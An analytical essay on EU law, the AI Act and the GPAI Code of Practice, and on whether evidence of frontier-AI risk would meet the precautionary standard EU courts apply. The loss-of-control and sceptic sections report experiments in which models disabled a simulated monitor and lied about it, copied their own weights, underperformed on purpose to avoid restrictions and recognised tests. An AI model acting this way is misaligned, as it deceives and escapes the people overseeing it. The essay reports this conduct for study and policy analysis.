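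A law based on Article 114 has to improve the working of the market, so the EU could not use the article solely to prevent a catastrophe. But the article also requires a high level of protection, which provides a basis for precaution, because the judges in *Artegodan* derived the general principle partly from clauses of this kind. A court could interpret an unclear duty in the AI Act in the light of the principle, as the Court of Justice did with the Habitats Directive, at least where the danger was to health or safety.

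Article 114 also limits how cautious a single country can be. Member states may not impose their own restrictions on the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. A government that found the common rules too lax would probably have to use the treaty's procedure for stricter national rules, which requires new scientific evidence.

Article 16 has less to do with precaution. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right, and police can breach it even when there is no scientific doubt about the consequences. A legislator who restricts facial recognition to protect that right is responding to a known intrusion.

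### Are the bans precautionary?

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and systems that manipulate people in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of 'substantive enforcement'") that an amendment extends the prohibitions, from 2 December 2026, to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content that shows a person without their consent.

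Some legal scholars regard these bans as precautionary, even though they are not labelled that way. The legislature acted before the damage occurred, and an authority does not have to estimate how likely a social-scoring scheme is to seriously harm someone before stopping it.

Most of the AI Act's bans have little to do with scientific uncertainty. The legislature prohibited social scoring because it considered it incompatible with human dignity and equality, and further research would probably not change that judgment. A precautionary ban, as the Commission defines it, is a provisional measure taken because data are missing. The ban on manipulation comes closer because it covers harm that is only likely, but ordinary preventive rules also cover likely harm. None of these bans stops a company from training or releasing a frontier model.

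### The compute threshold

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk are more likely to contain the principle. They define systemic risk to include "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so the harm need not have happened yet. The definition also includes dangers to rights and democracy, which the EU's precautionary principle may not cover.

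A general-purpose model falls under these rules if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are difficult to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computers perform on decimal numbers, to train it. A machine that performed a million billion of these operations every second would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold.

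The provider of such a model must notify the Commission and has four main duties under Article 55:

- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to report serious incidents;
- to protect the model against theft and intrusion.

The presumption works like precaution because the Commission does not have to show that a model is dangerous before these duties apply. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, so it bears the burden of proof on this one question. This falls far short of the strong version of the principle because, unlike a pesticide manufacturer, the provider does not need prior approval, and the duties mostly produce information and safeguards.

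Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. A smaller model could be more dangerous than its compute suggests, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, worry that the threshold will also cover models that are less dangerous than their compute suggests. In a statement reprinted with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures of capability as well.

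Raising the threshold has a drawback because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Suppose a model released this year could help an amateur make a nerve agent. In two years it may no longer match the most advanced models, although it would be just as dangerous as before. The present threshold would still cover it, but a higher one might not. Chemicals legislation does not have this problem because it classifies a substance by its own hazards, not by comparison with more dangerous substances.

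Article 93, on the Commission's power to intervene, is closest to the case law. If the Commission has evaluated a model and the results raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it may require the provider to reduce that risk. It may also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A "substantiated" concern must rest on more than conjecture, but it doesn't require proof of harm. The judges in *Artegodan* set a similar standard for withdrawing a medicine.

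### The seventh recital of the Safety and Security chapter

In the seventh recital of the Safety and Security chapter, the signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess because the data are missing or poor. The one consequence they draw is that providers, when identifying systemic risks, should take account of extrapolations from current trends in how quickly people adopt models and how research and development is progressing.

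Under the recital, a developer should consider more than what its model can do today and who uses it today. This is sensible because the technology changes quickly, and current evidence may be out of date before the model is a year old. But the recital does not shift the burden of proof, require a ban or even state the weak version of the precautionary principle.

The recital also applies precaution to identifying risks. This is unusual because identifying a risk is part of risk assessment, and the Commission's guidance places the principle in risk management.

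#### How the wording changed

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) presented in November, does not name the precautionary principle in its preamble or in its recitals on systemic risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added the recital a month later, with a reference to the treaty article on the environment. The recital changed little in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the final version differs in two respects.

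| Version | Treaty article cited | How signatories treat trends |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No precaution recital | No precaution recital |
| December 2024 | Article 191 | They "will take" them into account |
| March 2025 | Article 191 | They "will take" them into account |
| July 2025 | None | They recognise that they "should" |

Removing the reference to Article 191 may have been a matter of legal accuracy, since the article covers environmental policy and most of the dangers in the Code are not environmental. The general principle from *Artegodan* is a better basis. But the reference had tied the recital to a body of law, and without it a developer could more easily claim that "precautionary principle" means whatever the signatories want.

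The change from "will" to "should" turned a promise into an acknowledgement, but this matters less in practice than it seems, because signatories have separate, firmer commitments to consider trends.

### From a trend to a decision

Suppose that a few hospitals use a frontier model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and that the number doing so doubles every six months. A fault today would affect a few wards, but after three years of this growth the same fault could disrupt emergency care in much of Europe at once.

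Under the chapter's rules on identification, the developer compiles a list of possible systemic risks, using information from outside its own tests, which can include incident databases, expert interviews and forecasts of general trends. The recital makes it harder for the developer to omit the risk to hospitals on the grounds that few of them use the model now. The developer still has to decide whether the danger meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the condition that it be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

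Signatories have no such choice about four risks, which they must always treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer that considers loss of control science fiction must still analyse it. This fixed list therefore does more than the recital to address the dangers that advocates of precaution mention most often.

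The developer then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. This is possible even if the recital applies because nobody can make a complete assessment, since the estimate can be qualitative, such as "unlikely" combined with "high impact". The Commission's guidance on precaution also accepts assessments without numbers.

Next, the developer compares the result with criteria that it has set itself. For the four fixed risks, these must include measurable tiers defined by what the model can do. It must also add a **safety margin**, a gap between the level it considers acceptable and the level it allows the model to reach. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

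- The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when someone gives it better tools.
- The tests may have failed to bring out everything it can do.
- Users may get around the safeguards.

Finally, signatories commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, signatories must take measures before proceeding. These can include withholding or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

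This is the most precautionary part of the Code, though the drafters did not call it that. The safety margin resembles one of Stewart's four rules. The decision rule comes close to the strong version, because the developer may not go ahead until it has made a positive case for doing so. It must set out that case, and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, in a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

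The weakness is that the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. In *Pfizer* the judges left that decision to politicians, and a company has no more democratic legitimacy than a scientific committee. The second and third drafts of the Code restrained developers slightly more, by requiring them to define a tier at which a risk would be unacceptable, at least without safeguards. The final text requires only that one of the tiers be higher than any the model has reached.

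### Proportionate to what?

The chapter's third recital covers proportionality. Signatories recognise that they should match their assessment and mitigation to the systemic risks, and that greater risks call for closer scrutiny and more detailed reports. This is compatible with precaution in EU law, which requires every precautionary measure to be proportionate, but it is hard to apply when the size of the risk is unknown.

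The drafters originally wanted stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm" as well as for risks known to be high, according to their drafting principles. In the third draft's recital on proportionality, they also called for more thorough measures the greater the uncertainty about what a model could do. The final recital does not mention uncertainty. A developer could now argue that a danger it cannot measure deserves only modest effort until there is better evidence, the argument the precautionary principle was meant to defeat.

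Other parts of the chapter weaken that argument. Under the first recital, signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can show that systemic risk is "conclusively ruled out". Under the ninth, they interpret all their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The safety margin explicitly covers uncertainty. The final text therefore still favours caution when the evidence is thin, but a supervisor has to combine several provisions to argue this.

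### A recital in a voluntary code

In EU law, recitals help judges interpret a text but do not create obligations. The precaution recital is weaker still, because it belongs to a code that no company has to sign. A signatory that ignored the recital would breach the Code only if it also broke one of the commitments.

The Code has some legal weight. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. However, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's official English text (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

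A developer that does not sign must still meet its Article 55 duties in some other way. It has not accepted the recital, so the Commission would have to rely on the Act itself or on the general principle to get the company to consider future trends.

### Research and models for internal use

The Act applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 2 excludes models that exist only for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act also excludes military and national security uses.

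Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The two provisions are easiest to reconcile if the duties cover the earlier development of any model that the company goes on to release. The Code fits this reading, since signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life, including before release, but must complete a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market.

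A model that never leaves the company is harder to classify. According to recital 97 of the Act, the obligations should not apply to a model that its provider uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only sorts a company's old files would be exempt. But a company might use an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next public one. It is unclear whether that counts as "essential" for the product, since human engineers could have written the code, though more slowly.

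Frontier AI can cause harm before release, unlike a consumer product such as a toaster, for which it makes sense to start regulating at the point of sale. Someone can steal a model before it is released, and a model under test can cause damage outside the laboratory. Gao reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post.

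The Code narrows this gap a little. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by their existing models, whether or not they plan to sell it. When they report on a model, they also describe how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This gives the AI Office some warning about models inside the laboratories, but no clear power over a model that stays there. Extending the duties to all internal models would probably require the legislature to amend the Act.

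### Do legal scholars consider the Act precautionary?

Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU digital law, including the AI Act, is moving away from its precautionary roots. For food and medicines, companies supply the data and public agencies decide whether a product is safe enough, whereas digital law largely leaves companies to assess their own risks. The largest online platforms, for example, must examine each year how their services affect elections, public health and fundamental rights.

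The harms have also changed. Officials can measure a pollutant in micrograms per cubic metre, but they have no comparable unit for discrimination or the loss of privacy. Vargas and De Gregorio say the EU therefore judges digital risks more by constitutional values than by science, and prefers reports and corrections to bans. They see this as a response to the power of technology companies, which hold data and expertise that regulators lack. They still find elements of precaution in the Act's prohibitions and compute threshold.

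Other scholars read the Act as precaution tempered by proportionality. On their account, the bans cover risks that society will not tolerate whatever the benefit, while most uses of AI pose so little risk that the Act leaves them alone. High-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or helps to run a power grid, fall in between. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems, which require providers to reduce the risk until what remains is acceptable. Safety engineers have a similar standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which they stop only when the burden of reducing the risk further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

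Vargas and De Gregorio are most convincing about these high-risk systems. If recruitment software rejects too many women, a regulator mainly has to decide how much unfairness the law tolerates, which toxicology cannot settle. Their account fits frontier models less well, because an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid would do physical damage, Article 55 requires state-of-the-art testing, and the Commission can run its own evaluations. They also tie precaution more closely to measurable hazards than EU law does, since the principle exists for cases in which nobody can calculate the probability of harm.

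They do, however, describe well who decides under the frontier rules. The developer sets the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the results, and the AI Office sees the reasoning afterwards. So the rules are fairly precautionary about when duties begin, because they do not wait for proof of danger, but much less precautionary about who chooses the level of protection.

### Signatures and enforcement

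In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the precaution recital but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The list did not include Meta or leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Members of the public can also submit complaints, and people who work with AI providers can make confidential reports. The chairs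 of the Code asked for such a reporting channel in 2025.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The chairs had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. This matters for precaution because the Commission can require changes to a risky model only if an evaluation substantiates its concern. Without enough evaluators, it would depend on what developers reported about themselves.

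The AI Office has started with its mildest tool. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each is titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on EU rules, found them less simple than the title suggests.

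## Would the evidence on frontier AI pass the courts' test?

The AI Office needs evidence of a serious danger to restrict a model, and a new EU law against frontier AI would need evidence too. Since *Pfizer*, the EU courts have asked whether the data available at the time supported the existence of a risk, without requiring proof of it. No court has yet applied this test to frontier AI, so any view of the outcome is a prediction.

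The evidence is strong for cyberattacks, mixed for biological weapons and preliminary for loss of control. For human extinction, there is little beyond argument and expert opinion.

Much of this evidence appears in two international reviews. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assessed research published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts from every region of the world, followed in July. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first review and co-chairs the panel behind the second, so their agreement is a little less impressive than agreement between unconnected groups.

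### Cyberattacks

Cyber ability is fairly easy to measure, because a model either breaks into a test system or fails. In CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks, AI agents have to reproduce known flaws in real software. The best score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in about a year, according to the United Nations panel. Models have also found flaws that nobody knew about, including one that had survived 27 years in an operating system famous for its security. Firefox's developers fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models.

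Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, and that nobody had seen a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The finding about long attacks is already out of date, at least in simulations. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds imitation company networks and lets models try to break in. In April 2026 a model completed one of these tests for the first time, on a small network with weak defences. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models have since broken into a much better defended network in every completed run, although its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

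The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. The difference would matter to a court, because a hazard becomes a risk only through use. But safeguards sometimes fail, and they are easy to remove from an **open-weight model**, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Both reviews report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in real attacks. It is much harder to say how much damage AI has added, because a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now judges that the evidence calls for action, as the title of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) indicates.

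In *Pfizer* the Council had studies of how resistance might spread, but no figure for how often it did. An authority worried about AI-assisted attacks now has repeated, controlled demonstrations of the dangerous ability, but no figure for how many extra attacks result from it. This evidence would very probably be enough to show that the risk is not hypothetical. It is arguably strong enough that some rules against this danger would count as ordinary prevention rather than precaution. The weak point is that the EU precautionary principle may not cover attacks that cause only financial losses.

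### Biological weapons

Nobody can run the decisive experiment of seeing whether amateurs with an AI model manage to build a biological weapon. Even a study that comes close may break national security law or a weapons treaty. Researchers therefore run **uplift studies**, which compare how well people with an AI model and people with only the internet do harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

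The results are mixed. Early uplift studies found small effects or none, mostly too small to distinguish from chance. But Bengio and colleagues note that these studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and tested models that newer ones soon overtook. In a more recent study, models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with substitute tasks. In a separate test of troubleshooting virology experiments, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of experts.

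Someone who knows what went wrong in an experiment may still be unable to fix it in the laboratory. Some experts think most novices would still be unable to obtain the equipment and regulated materials and carry out the complex procedures. The United Nations panel finds that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to make such weapons, but it also lists this subject among those on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

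Some developers have acted without waiting for confident conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI did much the same with two of its products, describing the step as a "precautionary approach" and acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence". Both companies were applying the weak version of the precautionary principle to their own products.

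A court would not accept a company's caution as a substitute for independent science, but it could treat the underlying tests as relevant data. Those tests and the uplift studies would together give an authority a plausible mechanism and partial experimental support, but no estimate of how often the harm would occur. The harm would also be to human health, which the principle plainly covers. The biological evidence would therefore probably pass the courts' test, though by a smaller margin than the cyber evidence. That judgement would have to change if further uplift studies with larger groups found no effect.

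### Loss of control

According to Bengio and colleagues, a serious loss of control would require an AI system to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position in which it could do real damage. They conclude that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas.

Researchers have seen early forms of these abilities in laboratories. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one experiment, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

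There is also evidence that AI systems can acquire goals nobody intended. In one study, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin. In another experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing people that the models' answers were right, but the answers did not improve.

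These experiments are harmless in themselves, and current agents still fail in ways that people can catch. The concern is what happens as agents work longer without supervision. The United Nations panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel also finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

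This is more than conjecture, since researchers have observed parts of the mechanism. But the danger that would justify strict rules lies mostly in models that don't exist yet, so regulators would have to infer it from the behaviour of weaker ones. By contrast, virginiamycin was already in animal feed when the Council banned it. *Alpharma* allows an authority to draw inferences from similar products, but future systems may differ considerably from present ones. On balance, the evidence would easily support duties to test and monitor, and might support a temporary restriction on models with particular abilities, but it offers little support for anything much more severe.

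### Extinction, and why "not zero" is not enough

None of these experiments measures the likelihood of human extinction. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think losing control of AI could plausibly lead to extinction, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite doesn't resolve this disagreement. It shows that the worry is common among specialists, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that anyone could test, and it covers a wider class of disasters than extinction.

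Developers' warnings have the same limitation. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI as writing that something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". When the United Nations (2026) announced the panel's report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He is right, but scientists could not have guaranteed that Pfizer's antibiotic was harmless either.

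Druzin and colleagues rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction is above zero. This is not enough in EU law. Saying that a risk is above zero means only that nobody can rule it out, which is also true of terrible effects from a new dye or a new radio mast. If that were sufficient, authorities would be back at the zero-risk standard that the judges rejected in *Pfizer*.

A restriction that rested on a non-zero risk alone would be justified forever, however safe frontier AI became, because safeguards cannot remove all risk. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for binding rules on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, yet he acknowledges that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero".

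The EU test concerns the kind of support a risk has, so a low probability does not automatically rule a risk out. For example, if engineers find a crack in a dam that could make it fail, the risk has scientific support even if failure is very unlikely. A researcher's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe may have much weaker support if it rests on intuition alone, even though the probability is much higher.

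Severity matters once there is evidence of a mechanism, because politicians may then decide to tolerate less risk. An advocate would do better to start from the experiments on loss of control, or from the biological evidence, and present extinction as the worst outcome of a danger that researchers have begun to study. Under the test the EU courts apply, an unsupported possibility is not enough. Some advocates would say it should count when the stakes are this high, which is a consistent view about how to decide without probabilities.

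### What a sceptic would tell the court

A company challenging a strict AI rule could make a serious case. It could argue that experts disagree so widely about loss of control that there is no scientific finding to rely on. It could also call the experiments artificial, since researchers tell a model to succeed at all costs, build a fake monitoring system for it to disable, and then report that it did so. Test scores can also mislead, because models sometimes memorise the answers during training. In 2025 one system finished in the top 3 per cent of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved no problems in a professional contest.

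Critics also object to forecasts. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI is meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Measurements show that AI systems can complete increasingly long software tasks, but extending that trend into the future is a guess.

Finally, the companies that raise the alarm may profit from it. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small firms cannot. *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026) ("Why AI is not going to kill us all within ten years"), published by the French labour magazine NVO, makes a similar complaint from a very different political position.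 It describes the extinction theory as a belief that research has repeatedly refuted and that helps technology giants influence regulation.

Disagreement among experts would not defeat a precautionary measure, since the Commission's guidance lets officials rely on a credible minority of them. NVO also overstates its case in claiming refutation, because both international reviews describe the question as open.

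The complaint about artificial tests is fair for much of the work on loss of control, but weak for cyberattacks, where models have found real flaws in software that millions of people use. Artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and outside teams have sometimes got a model to do more than its developer's own tests had shown it could.

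A commercial motive is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. Some of the companies' behaviour also costs them money. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic recently postponed releases and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. They also report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. An authority defending a rule in court would still be wise to rely on government tests where it can, because the *Pfizer* judges asked for independent advice and developers are not independent.

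The sceptics' case is strongest on forecasts. An authority can cite measurements of present models, but for superintelligence it would have to rely almost entirely on forecasts.

### The evidence dilemma

Both reviews describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective rules that are hard to remove, but those that wait for clear evidence may be too late to prevent the harm.

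Even a careful assessment can go out of date quickly. A new model overtook Bengio and colleagues' finding on long cyberattacks about two months after they published it. A law that took three years to draft would have started from a picture of the technology that was wrong before the first vote.

Evidence is slow to emerge partly because developers control much of it. The United Nations panel observes that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. Tests also stop showing which model is more capable once every leading model scores almost perfectly. The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends tests that change over time, closer access for trusted evaluators, and monitoring of models after release.

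The EU precautionary principle eases the dilemma because it allows an authority to act on an incomplete assessment. But the authority still needs some assessment, and it may not be able to make one if developers control the information.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They wanted researchers to study AI's **marginal risk**, the danger it adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. In 2025 they and three others published a further article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, in the journal *Science*.

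Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable but object to setting the standard too high, mainly because the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them, and Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than subtle ones. There is also no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens, and the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

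They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded certainty to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to AI or data companies. Its authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. The tobacco comparison fits some opponents of regulation better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask governments to restrain them, which tobacco companies did not usually do.

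More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a certain model. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

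So the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Both would ask for good evidence before a highly committal measure. Bommasani and his co-authors also favoured a registry, evaluations and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in these. The two sides still disagree about how much should be compulsory now and how heavy the burden would be. Casper and colleagues call the drawback of a registration rule practically negligible, which is plausible for a large laboratory that has to complete a form. Some of the 15 measures they propose, such as independent risk assessments, would cost a small firm much more.

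By their count in February 2025, the EU already had nine of those 15 measures in full and five in part, more than any other government they examined. One of the partial measures was independent third-party assessment. A rule that made a model's release depend on such an assessment would go beyond process regulation and would need stronger evidence.

### A release suspension, step by step

Suppose Parliament and the Council adopted a law requiring independent evaluators to clear any frontier model that exceeds a set level of ability in cyberattacks or biology before its developer may release it in the EU. A developer challenges the law as disproportionate and unscientific. The steps below follow the Commission's guidance and the case law, but the conclusions are only analysis.

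#### Who does the scientific assessment?

The law would need two kinds of assessment, one to justify the threshold and another for each model.

The legislature could use the two international reviews and the British test results to justify the threshold. It should not rely on them alone, because the reviews cover the whole field and do not specify the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The panel of independent scientists that already advises under the AI Act could be asked for a specific opinion on that level. Under *Pfizer*, as much of this opinion as possible would have to be public. Evaluators often withhold biological results for good reasons, so a published summary with a confidential annex might be the best compromise.

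The evaluators would need enough staff and the developer's cooperation for each model. The AI Office has few evaluators, so it would probably have to rely on outside experts. The law should still leave the final decision to the Commission, since it would be odd to let a private testing company decide how much risk Europeans must accept.

#### What uncertainty remains?

Much remains uncertain, and the legislature should admit it. Nobody knows how many extra attacks a given model would cause, whether defenders would gain more from it than attackers, or how many novices could turn biological advice into a weapon. It is also unclear how long a developer's safeguards would hold.

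These gaps would not make the risk hypothetical, since there are controlled tests of the dangerous abilities. The legislature would have a weaker case if it added loss of control as a main reason for the law, because the evidence for that risk is thinner and suspending a model's release would do little if the model is already running inside its developer's laboratory.

#### Is the suspension proportionate?

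The developer's best objection is that the law would not achieve its aim. It would apply only in the EU, so an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a hospital in Lyon. Competitors would also catch up. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

But a few months can be valuable, as the 423 repairs to Firefox in one month show. A developer might also delay its worldwide release to avoid running two release schedules. The judges in the beef case asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate", and a suspension that gives defenders a head start probably isn't. But the law would have to let defenders use the model during the suspension. When models first showed such abilities in April 2026, their developers gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their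 software. If the EU kept the model from its own defenders as well, the suspension could make Europe less safe.

The next objection is that milder measures would be enough. For a closed model this is quite persuasive, because the developer can release it with safeguards, watch how people use it and withdraw it if the safeguards fail. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The case for suspension is therefore much stronger for open-weight models, and the irreversibility of their release would be an objective reason to treat them differently. For closed models, the legislature could require clearance only where the evaluators find the safeguards inadequate.

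Even then, the law would miss some of the danger. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Many of these tools are not frontier models and would fall below the threshold. This gap would not invalidate the law, because a measure need not deal with every source of a danger, but the developer would ask why the EU had started with its product.

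Delay would hurt patients, programmers and companies that could have used the model, and the fipronil case shows why the legislature should examine these effects. A deadline for the evaluators would limit the harm. Without one, a queue at an understaffed office could turn the suspension into a ban. Amodei has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a laboratory may use a new model to develop the next one. That proposal has a different purpose, but it gives some idea of how long a delay one leading developer thinks the industry could bear.

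Developers must also be able to obtain clearance. If evaluators had to certify that a model was safe, no developer could satisfy them. They should instead ask whether the model is below the threshold, or whether its safeguards reduce the risk to a level the legislature has set in advance.

#### When is it reviewed?

The law should provide for an early review, because the evidence changes within months. Reviews twice a year would not be excessive while the abilities of AI agents keep growing at their recent rate. Better defences might justify raising the threshold, and new evidence from uplift studies might justify lowering it. Developers could reasonably pay to produce much of this evidence, since they control the models.

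With these conditions, the suspension would probably survive in court, especially for open-weight models. It would be much easier to challenge if it lacked a deadline, an examination of costs, or access for defenders.

### A permanent ban on superintelligence

Suppose the law instead banned anyone in the EU from ever developing superintelligence. Its supporters could cite the same scientific reviews in the same courts, but they would have trouble from the start.

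For the suspension, evaluators can examine a model and compare it with the threshold. No superintelligence exists to examine, so an assessment of one would have to rely on laboratory results from much weaker models, trends, and theoretical arguments about how a far more capable system would behave. This evidence has some value. If the feedback that trains models sometimes rewards them for misleading people, it is reasonable to worry about what a more capable model would learn from the same process. But the conclusion goes far beyond what the experiments show, and experts disagree about whether the inference is sound.

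The law would also have to define what it prohibits. A threshold in cyber ability can refer to named tests, but "superintelligence" has no agreed measure, so a developer could not easily tell in advance whether its next training run would be illegal.

The remaining uncertainty about the suspension is how large a demonstrated danger is, whereas for the ban it is whether the dangerous system is possible, whether it would have harmful goals and whether anyone could control it. A court that deferred heavily to the legislature might still find the concern more than hypothetical, since EU judges rarely replace a political judgement about risk with their own. Predictions are least certain at this step.

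Proportionality is harder for the ban's supporters to satisfy, because the suspension is a less restrictive alternative. Their best answer is that the checks on each new model may stop working. If models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, a dangerous system could pass every check, and there might be no second chance after its release. Models do sometimes recognise tests, but a dangerous system passing every check and leaving no second chance is still a forecast.

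Even if a court accepted the whole argument, the argument would support only a pause that begins when evaluators can no longer trust their tests and ends if they find better ones. The ban would also give up benefits that nobody can estimate, and even some supporters of regulation reject it. Amodei wants binding rules but considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

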